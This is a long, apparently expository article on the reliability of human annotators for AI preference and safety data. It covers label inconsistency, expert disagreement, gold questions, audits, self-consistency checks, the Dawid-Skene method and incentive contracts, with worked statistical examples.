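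The two wordings of the reactor prompt received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the difference in wording shifted ratings mostly in one direction. One version mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded more like ordinary engineering. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of annotators gave the two wordings ratings more than 30 points apart, but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

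These results do not show how much of the change came from the wording, because *PluriHarms* did not ask anyone to rate an identical prompt twice. Some annotators might have changed their rating by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points.

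### Could it be carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not fully explain inconsistent labels, although it is a simpler explanation than missing or constructed preferences. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate obvious items sensibly. The inconsistencies also vary with content and wording, which they would not expect if people were answering at random.

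*PluriHarms* provides good evidence that most of its annotators were not ignoring the task. The study hid three instructions among the prompts, such as one to give a rating between 40 and 60, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining annotators rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7.

Three checks are unlikely to catch someone whose attention lapses occasionally. A person who skims one item in ten would pass all three about 73% of the time (0.9³), or more often if a careless rating fell in the requested range. Lapses can also depend on content, since people may pay least attention to a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the four measurement artifacts to inattention or confusion about the task.

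Asking an annotator to look again and give a reason would help show whether they overlooked an error or have no settled view. After an oversight, they will usually correct the label and keep it corrected, but without a settled view they may change it again. Oversights probably explain much of the rise in agreement when OpenAI's summarisation researchers discussed the pairs they had labelled.

### Inconsistency and lenient ratings

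Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators' mistakes lean in one direction rather than mainly adding random error, because less consistent annotators in *PluriHarms* gave lower harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

This analysis measures something different from repeated labels. AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

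inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose a strict annotator rates three increasingly dangerous self-harm prompts at 90, 95 and 100, while a lenient one rates them at 20, 60 and 100. The lenient annotator's ratings vary far more, though both put the prompts in the right order. Dividing by each person's usual variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The link with leniency may therefore partly reflect how strict annotators use the top of the scale.

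Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether the differences could change a final decision. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting ratings above the midpoint as harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to combine two comparisons. The label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, which makes 28 in total, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half would then account for 17 flips, or 11.3%.

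Even that rate may be unusually high, because the researchers chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of their harm scale, where a few votes can easily change the result. A flipped label is also not necessarily more correct than the original, because there was no guideline for deciding which majority was right.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators' traits, including age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures, predicted inconsistency. None had a clear effect among the 97 annotators in the model, though small effects remain possible. The theme of the prompts accounted for about half of the remaining variation, and differences between annotators for only about a ninth. A developer therefore couldn't expect to find consistent annotators through a background questionnaire. The inconsistency ratio cannot be used to tell whether some people are much better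 than others at repeating their own labels.

### Experts who read a criterion differently

Annotators may label the same content differently because they interpret the criteria differently, and repeated items can miss this cause. Two annotators who understand "helpful" differently may each give an item the same label every time they see it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, a statistical check for items that different groups interpret differently.

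In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), interviews explained a striking disagreement. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, without knowing which of four models had written each response. They used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions, after spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

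Agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the scale for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

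In the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Each applied a fairly clear rule, but the rules were different. The correlation was also low because the stricter psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score, which left little variation for anyone else's scores to correlate with.

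The psychiatrists disagreed despite their expertise because they had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would put people off seeking help, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. They disagreed most about responses involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those involving ADHD. Their medical training had not given them a shared rule for what an AI should say about itself.

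Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would resolve the disagreement, because it could press experts to abandon defensible clinical views. This objection is serious if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think, and pluralists would want to preserve the difference. A rule-based project could resolve much of the disagreement about boundaries by adding one sentence on whether a response must state that it comes from an AI. The strict psychiatrist could apply that rule even if they thought it was wrong.

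Other disagreements would be harder to settle this way. The psychiatrists' ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they based both on an overall impression of risk. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were also closely correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Defining each scale better might help, as might asking for the ratings at different times.

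The study included only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can disagree this much, but not that they usually do. Each psychiatrist rated every response once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure whether they would give the same ratings again. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the psychiatrists may have described their reasoning as more orderly than it was.

### Order, fatigue and distress

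An annotator's label may also depend on where a response appears. A project can test this by showing the same pair again with the responses swapped. An annotator who picks the left-hand response both times has chosen a different response each time.

Suppose an annotator picks the left-hand response without thinking on 20% of pairs and judges the rest carefully. If a new model's response always appears on the left, the model will win 60% of evenly matched pairs (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50). Placing responses in random positions removes this advantage, but the unthinking choices still add random error. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for order effects but did not run one on their data.

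If fatigue affects labels, they should change during a session. The annotators in *PluriHarms* took a median of 65 minutes and saw the prompts in different random orders, so researchers could compare ratings of the same prompts early and late in the task. Giving each annotator a few of the same items at the start and end of a shift would test this more directly. If labels change mainly at the end, the remedy is a shorter shift or more breaks.

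In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain from stress or distressing content come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. In the medicines pair, they would favour the warm answer with the error. The strain might come from the preference task itself, if it includes prompts about abuse or self-harm, or from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same company.

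An effect like this could remain after averaging, however many labels the developer collects. For illustration, if 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), turning an even split into 53 to 47. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels, and rely mainly on reports of psychological harm among content moderators.

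They propose an audit and five predictions. The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses will grow as they see more distressing content, but testing it requires developers' private records. The other four are about how trained models behave. One, for example, predicts that models will offer more validation before giving advice when users are in distress. Such behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a developer may have made the model warm on purpose.

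Auditors with access to labels and timestamps could check whether annotators' preferences shift after they have seen many sensitive prompts. They would have to allow for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, any of which could produce a similar drift. If labels remained stable after those adjustments, the hypothesis that exposure shifts preferences would lose much of its support.

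## How an annotator's quality score is calculated

A quality score is a number calculated from an annotator's labels that a project can use to decide who needs more training and who may keep working. The project calculates it by comparing those labels with answers fixed in advance, a trusted reviewer's labels, other annotators' labels, or the annotator's own earlier labels for the same items. Many projects make several of these comparisons. HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, a manual page for a widely used annotation program, describes a table that lists each annotator's agreement with other annotators, with fixed answers and with a model's predictions, along with reviewers' verdicts and the time spent. These numbers can conflict, because annotators with similar tastes can agree with one another and still do badly on the fixed answers.

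### Gold questions

Gold questions are items whose correct label the project has already decided. Annotators label them along with their ordinary work, and their score is the share they get right. The labelling company Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes using them as an entrance quiz and as a check during the work. Annotators must stay above a minimum accuracy to remain on the job, and the project can discard the work of those who fall below it. On Labelbox, according to its *Benchmark* page, the first five items in each annotator's queue are gold questions, and every later item has a 10% chance of being one. Someone who labelled 1,000 items would answer about 105 gold questions, if the project had prepared that many.

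If annotators can recognise gold questions, the score measures how they work when they know someone is checking. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* therefore recommends 50 to 100 questions that look just like the rest of the data. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* recommends at least 30 and advises replacing them every week so that annotators don't learn to recognise them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that the answers to golden questions should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer on a pair that is hard to judge reveals little about the annotator. They suggest using a reward model to select the pairs on which its prediction is furthest from 50%, then having experts remove any doubtful ones. The experts are needed because some of the reward model's most certain predictions still disagreed with the human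 labels, although over 90% of them matched on most of the six datasets tested.

They also tested whether realistic gold questions work better than the usual survey attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", on ninety people recruited through the website Prolific. With both kinds of question, people who answered every check correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items than people who missed at least one, but the gap was wider with realistic questions. A likely reason is that someone who skims can still spot an instruction to select the first option. The result assumes that the ordinary items also have correct labels, which is doubtful for close pairs.

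Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty has a drawback for projects where following a guideline matters. The model is most certain when one response is better in every way, and an annotator who ignores the guideline will usually label such pairs correctly anyway. If one answer about two medicines is correct and friendly and the other is wrong and rude, people who put truth first and people who put warmth first will both choose the correct answer. The question can expose an annotator who guesses, but not one who applies a different rule. Appen more usefully advises that a gold question should be hard enough to test people but easy for anyone following the instructions. The original medicines pair meets that standard because the guideline determines the right label, whatever the annotator's taste.

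### Expert audits

In an audit, a trusted reviewer checks a sample of an annotator's finished labels. The sample comes from ordinary work, so there are no special test items for annotators to recognise, and the score covers the mix of easy and difficult pairs they actually labelled.

Even a simple audit leaves room for different scores. In Label Studio, a reviewer can accept an annotation, correct it and then accept it, or reject it. HumanSignal calculates one score from the latest verdict on each annotation:

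acceptance score = (accepted + fixed and accepted) / reviewed

HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard* describes another score, the performance score, which averages every verdict an annotation has received. An acceptance counts as 1, a rejection as 0, and a correction as the agreement between the annotator's version and the reviewer's. The page gives two examples of the performance score, and the acceptance scores below follow from the other formula.

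| History of one annotation | Acceptance score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected twice, then accepted | 100% | 33% |
| Rejected once, then fixed (42% agreement) and accepted | 100% | 21% |

The acceptance score is suitable for checking whether a project's finished data is usable. It is a poor measure of how well an annotator follows a guideline, because if a reviewer changes a preference label from A to B and accepts the result, the annotator gets full credit for a wrong label.

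A reviewer who sees the annotator's choice before judging may also accept a label they would not have given themselves. Blind audits, in which the reviewer labels the item from scratch, avoid this but take longer. Companies now automate some of the checking. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check each annotation against the project's quality rules, with human experts reviewing unusual cases. Other agents look for answers that a language model may have written and for behaviour that suggests low effort. An AI judge makes it affordable to audit every label, but the score then measures agreement with that judge's interpretation of the rules.

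### What agreement with an expert measures

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out what a blind audit can reveal. Their model assumes that an annotator labels a share η (eta) of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. When careful, the annotator chooses the first response with probability p, while the expert chooses it with probability pₑ.

Since a guess picks the first response half the time, the annotator's overall chance of choosing it is ηp + (1 − η)/2. The labels match if both people choose the first response or both choose the second. Adding those two probabilities and simplifying gives

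chance of agreement = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Averaging this quantity over many items gives c. It is close to 1 when the annotator and the expert share clear preferences, near 0 when either sees little difference between the options, and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

Suppose the expert chooses the guideline-favoured response 90% of the time on a given pair (pₑ = 0.9), and three annotators with different habits label similar pairs.

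| Annotator | Calculation | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, follows the guideline (p = 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 82% |
| Guesses every time | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 50% |
| Careful, holds the opposite opinion (p = 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 18% |

The faithful annotator never guesses but loses 18 points because both people occasionally choose the other response. The dissenter works just as hard and gets the lowest score of the three, 18%. Guessing without reading would raise the dissenter's score to 50%.

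Whether that is unfair depends on the project. In rule-based labelling, if the expert reads the guideline correctly, the dissenter's labels are worse than guesses because the errors are all in the same direction. In opinion-based labelling, the same score would penalize people for answering honestly. Liu and colleagues have the second case in mind, since they assume that careful people can legitimately prefer different responses and that most preference items have no true label.

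Few people disagree with a guideline on every item, and partial disagreement is harder to recognise. Suppose a careful annotator follows the guideline on 80% of such pairs and a personal rule on the other 20%. The expected score is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 18% = 69%. A second annotator who accepts the whole guideline but guesses on 40% of the pairs also scores (1 + 0.64 × 0.6)/2 = 69%. The first needs to learn or accept a rule and the second needs to concentrate, but an auditor can't tell them apart by score alone.

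### How many checks a score needs

Small differences in care produce even smaller differences in agreement. If c is 0.6, someone who is always careful (η = 1) agrees with the expert 80% of the time, and someone who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8) agrees 74% of the time. Suppose a project wants to tell these two apart with a 5% risk of failing the careful annotator and a 5% risk of passing the other. By the usual approximation for proportions, the number of checks is

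n = [1.645 × (√(0.80 × 0.20) + √(0.74 × 0.26)) / (0.80 − 0.74)]² ≈ 530

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. The six-point gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it would roughly quadruple the work.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar figure with a different method. For four preference datasets, they calculated the smallest combined risk of the two mistakes that any test could achieve. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a test needed between 100 and 500 checked labels to bring that risk down to what they call a reasonable level. On Skywork, it needed far fewer, because most of the pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would need to check several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the company could then simply hire the experts to do the labelling, but would have to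 find a way to assess them too.

The range is optimistic because it assumes an ideal test that knows the true chance of each label on every item, while a real auditor has only another person's choice. It also depends on estimates of how close the two responses in each pair are. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, those estimates came from reward models, adjusted to fit the recorded labels. For UltraFeedback, they came from GPT-4's scores, and for HelpSteer, from people's ratings of each response on five qualities. None of these directly measures how a large group of careful annotators would split on each pair.

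The same calculation for other values of c shows how much the choice of items matters.

| c | Score if always careful | Score if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 74% | 530 |
| 0.36 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

The top row describes perfect gold questions, which a careful annotator never gets wrong. Someone who guesses on a fifth of them has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 right in a row (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). So the companies' advice to prepare between 30 and 100 gold questions seems sensible for detecting guesswork, as long as the answers are beyond dispute. At c = 0.9, which allows for an occasional honest mistake, the project needs about 110 gold questions.

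Scores based on few checks are very uncertain. An annotator who gets 80 out of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives 74% to 86% for the same example, which is slightly too narrow. Centaur Labs' *Performance measurement* page describes a score that averages an annotator's results on their last 20 to 50 cases with known answers. For someone whose true accuracy is 80%, the margin of error would be about 18 points with 20 cases and 11 with 50.

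A short rolling average can still be useful because it drops quickly when someone's work gets much worse. Telling an 80% annotator from one who always guesses takes only about 25 checks. But two annotators who score 80% and 74% on their last 50 cases may well be equally good, so ranking them by these scores mostly reflects chance.

### Showing the same item twice

As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose repeating some items in the annotator's queue, which requires no expert or agreed answer. The self-consistency score is the share of repeated items to which the annotator gives the same label both times.

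If the annotator guessed the first time, the labels match half the time. If the annotator was careful, the second label may still differ, and Liu and colleagues write the chance of that as δ/2. The symbol δ (delta) therefore measures how unstable careful judgements are: 0 means that a careful annotator always repeats the label, and 1 means that careful labels match no more often than guesses. Putting the two cases together gives

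chance of a match = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

This is the audit formula with 1 − δ in place of c, so the table of sample sizes still applies. With δ = 0.1, annotators who are always careful match themselves 95% of the time, while those who guess on a fifth of items do so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated items would be enough to tell the two groups apart, compared with 530 expert audits at c = 0.6. Repeats work better than audits whenever 1 − δ is larger than c, which is likely if people differ from one another but each has settled views.

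Repeated items would also distinguish the two annotators who both scored 69% in the audit. With δ = 0.1, the careful one with a personal rule would match their own labels 95% of the time, and the one who guesses on 40% of the pairs only 77%. But this self-agreement score would also be 95% for both the faithful annotator and the careful dissenter, who agreed with the expert on only 18% of pairs. Because it detects guessing but not dissent, a rule-based project can't rely on it alone.

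A small δ is also an assumption. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.02 in their main calculations about pay and tried values up to 0.2. In the small repeat test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again only 68% of the time. If they were all careful throughout, δ would be about 0.64, and a project would need around 1,900 repeats, far more than the 530 audits. Those participants had no guideline, and some of the changes were to or from a tie, so δ may be much lower for rule-based work. A project would need to measure δ with annotators it already trusts before deciding what counts as a low score.

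The formula also treats the second look as careful whenever the first was. If an annotator's attention lapses independently each time, both labels are careful for only η² of the items, and an annotator with η = 0.8 and δ = 0 would match 82% of the time instead of 90%, which makes lapses easier to detect. Memory and shortcuts have the opposite effect. An annotator who remembers a guess can repeat it, and one who always picks the longer response will have a perfect score without reading either one, even if the order of the responses is swapped.

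### Agreement with colleagues

If several annotators label the same item, a project can score each of them by how often they match the others. Suppose eight out of ten people choose response A and two choose B. Each person who chose A matches seven of the other nine (78%), while each person who chose B matches one (11%). Label Studio offers two ways to measure agreement on the item as a whole, according to HumanSignal. The "consensus" method reports the share who chose the most common answer, 80%. The "pairwise" method averages over all 45 pairs of people, 29 of which match, and reports 64%.

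Peer agreement takes little extra work to measure when a project already collects several labels per item, and it quickly identifies people who label differently from everyone else. In the medicines pair, though, those people are the two who followed the guideline. Passonneau and Carpenter say that in agreement statistics "two wrongs make a right", because annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Two annotators with 80% accuracy who err independently will agree on the wrong label for only 4% of items (0.2 × 0.2), but annotators' mistakes are often not independent. For example, when one of the two researchers helped to label names in a collection of documents, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

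A project can also turn peer agreement into a gold standard unintentionally. Labelbox treats the first set of annotations submitted for an item as the consensus until a reviewer picks another, and a project can then use the consensus annotations as gold answers. If no reviewer intervenes, the project may score everyone else against whichever label was submitted first.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

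Simple peer agreement gives every colleague's label the same weight, even if that colleague is guessing. A better method estimates each person's reliability and the true labels together. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers and nobody knows which is right.

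It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without any correct answers, but the pattern of agreement contains the information. Suppose that Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%. Chloe agrees with both of the others only a little more than chance, so she is probably the least accurate. If each person is equally accurate on all pairs and they err independently, then for any two of them

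agreement − 0.5 = 2 × (first accuracy − 0.5) × (second accuracy − 0.5)

The three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Solving them gives 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Chloe. For instance, Ana's and Ben's accuracies are 0.4 and 0.3 above 50%, and 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is how far their 74% agreement rate is above 50%.

Dawid and Skene's method can handle many annotators, missing labels and more than two possible answers. It also allows an annotator to be better at recognising one answer than another. A program can start by treating the majority label of each item as true. It then estimates, for each possible true answer, how often each annotator gives each label. Next, it recalculates the probability that each answer is true for each item, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.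 Dawid and Skene call this procedure, the EM algorithm, "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example in which the method's result differs from the majority label. To adapt it to safety labels, suppose that 20% of responses are unsafe and that the three annotators have the following habits.

| Annotator | Flags an unsafe response | Flags a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% |
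| Second | 65% | 30% |
| Third | 90% | 20% |

The first two flag a response and the third does not. To compare the explanations, multiply how common each kind of response is by the chance of these three labels:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The response is unsafe with probability 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three annotators flagged it. The probability is low because unsafe responses are rare, the first two annotators often flag safe responses, and the third seldom misses an unsafe one.

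Unlike a plain agreement score, the method can use labels from imperfect annotators. Someone who flags too much may agree poorly with colleagues, but their rare decision not to flag a response is strong evidence that it is safe. An annotator who flags 90% of safe and unsafe responses alike provides no evidence, so the calculation gives their labels no weight. When Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 paid online workers labelling each example, it estimated most labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. Preference projects rarely collect nearly that many labels per item, and a project with one label for most items can estimate error rates only from the items that annotators share.

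More seriously, the agreement rates of Ana, Ben and Chloe fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% just as well as 90%, 80% and 60%, so the method has to assume that annotators are mostly right. If nine out of ten forget the rule about high-stakes questions, it will rate the nine as accurate and the tenth, who follows the guideline, as almost always wrong, and will count the tenth's labels as evidence for the opposite response. A project can reduce this risk by fixing the true labels of some gold questions in the calculation, which ties the estimates to the guideline, as long as those questions test the forgotten rule.

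### When the gold answer is wrong

Gold questions can contain mistakes. If three out of 20 gold answers are wrong, an annotator who follows the guideline perfectly scores 85%, while one who misreads it in the same way as the person who wrote the answers scores 100%. With a 90% pass mark, the project would remove the faithful annotator and keep the other.

Unusual results can reveal such errors. Scale AI's *Rapid Quality* page says that on a healthy project, average accuracy on the gold questions forms a bell curve centred on 70 to 80%. Two peaks, or many questions below about 40%, may mean that the instructions need work. Scale AI also advises checking the expected answer when accuracy is very low. This is good advice for a choice between two responses because guessing alone would produce 50%, so if only 20% of annotators get a question right, most of them share a reason for choosing the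 other response.

When most annotators miss the same gold question, the gold answer may be wrong or they may share a misreading, and the percentage is the same either way. Someone has to reread the guideline to decide which it is. If the project always changed the gold answer to match the majority, its gold questions would gradually come to measure peer agreement. If most annotators have forgotten a rule, the gold answer is still correct, and the low score is a reason to teach the rule again.

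Annotators often know why a gold answer is wrong before the people running the project do. Appen lets them contest an answer and explain why. If the people running the project then edit or disable the question, the system recalculates the scores of everyone who missed it, and annotators who had failed because of it can return to work. Appen automatically pauses a job when too many people miss or contest its gold questions. Projects can also hide the answers to stop annotators from sharing them, but annotators then don't know they have been tested, so they can't contest the answers.

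Some gold answers are debatable but not wrong. Appen allows a project to accept several answers to a question, for example both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a social media post. For preference labels, a project could accept both "B slightly better" and "B much better". If both A and B were acceptable, the item would test nothing and the project should replace it. A change to the guideline can also make a correct gold answer wrong. Scale AI tells its customers to replace any questions that test the old rules, since otherwise the annotators who learn the new rules fastest will lose the most points.

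### Telling misreading from dissent

An annotator who chooses A in the medicines pair may not have noticed the error, may have forgotten the rule about medical questions, or may know the rule and think it is wrong. A single right-or-wrong score is the same in all three cases. Scoring the steps behind the label can distinguish them. The project could ask the annotator whether A contains an error, whether the question is high-stakes and which response the guideline favours, then compare each answer with its own gold answer.

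| A contains an error? | High-stakes? | Guideline favours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A | Missed the error |
| Yes | No | A | Misread the high-stakes condition |
| Yes | Yes | A | Forgot the rule or rejects it |
| Yes | Yes | B | Followed the guideline |

The labelling platform Labelbox can calculate agreement with a gold answer for one feature of an annotation or for the whole annotation. The score depends heavily on how a project combines the parts. Centaur Labs gives an example in which annotators select the colours of a red, white and blue flag from six options. Each colour they correctly select or correctly leave out earns a sixth of the marks. Choosing red and blue earns 83%, while choosing yellow and white earns 50%. By the same rule, choosing nothing would also earn 50%. In Appen's test questions, by contrast, one wrong part makes the whole question wrong.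 An annotator who gets each of five parts right 95% of the time would pass only 77% of such questions (0.95⁵).

Partial credit can hide the most important mistake in a preference label. An annotator who judges four minor criteria correctly but misses the factual error would score 80% and still choose the wrong response. Scoring the final label on its own and using the separate answers for diagnosis is safer. Asking for the facts separately might also change how people judge, as it did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, so a project should check that the extra questions don't shift the labels.

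Even with separate questions, a project can't tell whether an annotator forgot the rule or rejects it, but a short written reason often makes this clear. An annotator who writes "A is much more helpful and the error is slight" remembers two conditions of the trade-off rule but has forgotten the third, and needs a reminder. One who writes "A frightened patient needs kindness more than precision" is objecting to the rule. That annotator needs to be told to give the guideline's answer, and the objection may be worth passing on to whoever writes the guideline.

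Reasons take time to write and to read, so a project might ask for them only on gold questions that an annotator misses and on a few that they get right. Reasons are also easy to fake once annotators know which phrases reviewers like. A project can make honesty easier by asking which response the guideline favours and which one the annotator prefers, and scoring only the first answer. An annotator who answers B to the first question and A to the second has followed the guideline and openly disagreed with it without lowering their score.

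## How quality scores change what annotators do

Companies use quality scores to decide who gets a bonus, who gets more work and who has to leave. This gives annotators a reason to raise their scores, and working more carefully is only one way to do that. If the score measures agreement with colleagues, for example, an annotator can raise it by guessing their answers.

### Paying for care the company cannot see

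Checking two long answers against a guideline takes effort that the company can't see. A label shows which response the annotator chose, but not whether they read either one. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for effort it can measure only indirectly.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyse a model in which the annotator chooses η, the share of items to label carefully. Each side tries to maximise its own benefit:

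annotator's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − w

Here w is the pay, G(w) is what the pay is worth to the annotator, E(η) is the burden of the effort, and μ(η) is the value of the labels to the company. In the model, annotators dislike risk, so they would rather have a guaranteed $80 than an even chance of $60 or $100. If pay depends partly on luck, the company has to offer more to make up for the risk.

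With perfect monitoring, the company would see η and pay just enough to get the level of care it wanted. In practice it has only a score from n checks, such as expert audits or repeated items. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts based on that score. A pass-or-fail contract pays a base salary plus a bonus if the score reaches a pass mark, while a linear contract pays steadily more as the score rises.

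Suppose a project checks 100 labels and pays either $50 for at least 80 matches or $1 for every match. An annotator who worked a little more carefully would earn the following extra amounts on average.

| Change in true agreement rate | Chance of the bonus | Gain with the bonus | Gain at $1 per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | Stays near 0% | Less than 1 cent | $2 |
| 79% to 81% | 46% to 66% | About $10 | $2 |
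| 90% to 92% | Stays near 100% | About 4 cents | $2 |

The bonus strongly rewards improvement near the pass mark but gives people well above or below it almost no reason to change. It also depends heavily on luck. An annotator whose true rate is exactly 80% would get the bonus only 56% of the time, whereas linear pay would usually give the same person between $76 and $84.

Liu and colleagues judge each contract by its shortfall, meaning how much less the company benefits than it would with perfect monitoring. When the number of checks is large, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

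1 / √(I n log n) for the pass-or-fail bonus

1 / (I n) for linear pay

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the annotator's care. For audits and repeated items, I = c² / (1 − c²η²), where c is the constant from the agreement formula and is close to 1 when careful annotators nearly always pass a check. If the company wants annotators to be careful on 80% of items, I is about 0.47 when c is 0.6 and 1.68 when c is 0.9. With linear pay, one of the more informative checks is therefore worth about 3.6 of the others.

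To cut the shortfall to a tenth of its level at 100 checks, a company would need about 1,000 checks with linear pay and about 5,400 with the bonus. No contract, however complicated, can improve on the linear rate. But these rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is better for a project with only 30 checks.

Extra checks help less when there is a bonus, because annotators respond to them. When the score is noisy, annotators who want the bonus have to aim well above the pass mark. As extra checks make the score more precise, they can save effort by aiming closer to the mark, so some still miss the bonus through bad luck.

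A pass mark works much better if annotators can choose from only a few levels of effort, such as reading everything or guessing everything. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023 that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, and that no other contract improves faster. So a pass mark may be enough to deter outright guesswork, though linear pay is better at encouraging small improvements. If annotators did not mind risk, linear pay would match perfect monitoring with any number of checks, because only average pay would matter to them.

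In the model, annotators can choose only how much care to take, which is an important limit for rule-based projects. Liu and colleagues favour paying for self-consistency where people hold different but stable views. Under that scheme, an annotator who always picked the longer response, or carefully applied a personal rule, would earn at least as much as one who followed the guideline.

### Gold questions with a real bonus

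Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of score in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company estimates an annotator's commitment, θ, by finding the value that makes their answers to the gold questions most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. For a broad class of such scores, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks at the same slow rate, 1/√(n log n). According to the paper, linear pay again has a faster rate, 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much effort annotators choose to make.

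The paper offers two descriptions of a half-committed annotator. One is the familiar annotator who judges half the items carefully and guesses on the rest. The other reads everything but judges less sharply, which the paper represents by shrinking the gap between the two responses' rewards:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r1 − r2)))

The difference matters because the paper recommends choosing gold questions by how certain a reward model is about them. In its experiment, a question qualified only if the reward model favoured one response with a probability above 99.99%, or a reward gap of about 9.2. The formulas give these chances of choosing the better response.

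| Annotator | Gold question, gap 9.2 | Ordinary pair, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully committed (θ = 1) | 99.99% | 88% |
| Guesses on half the items | 75% | 69% |
| Judges less sharply (θ = 0.5) | 99% | 73% |

Questions with very clear answers can quickly expose an annotator who guesses, but they would rarely catch one who is less able to tell better responses from worse ones, even though that person's labels on ordinary questions are almost as poor. An annotator who reads hastily but notices glaring faults is probably more like the second.

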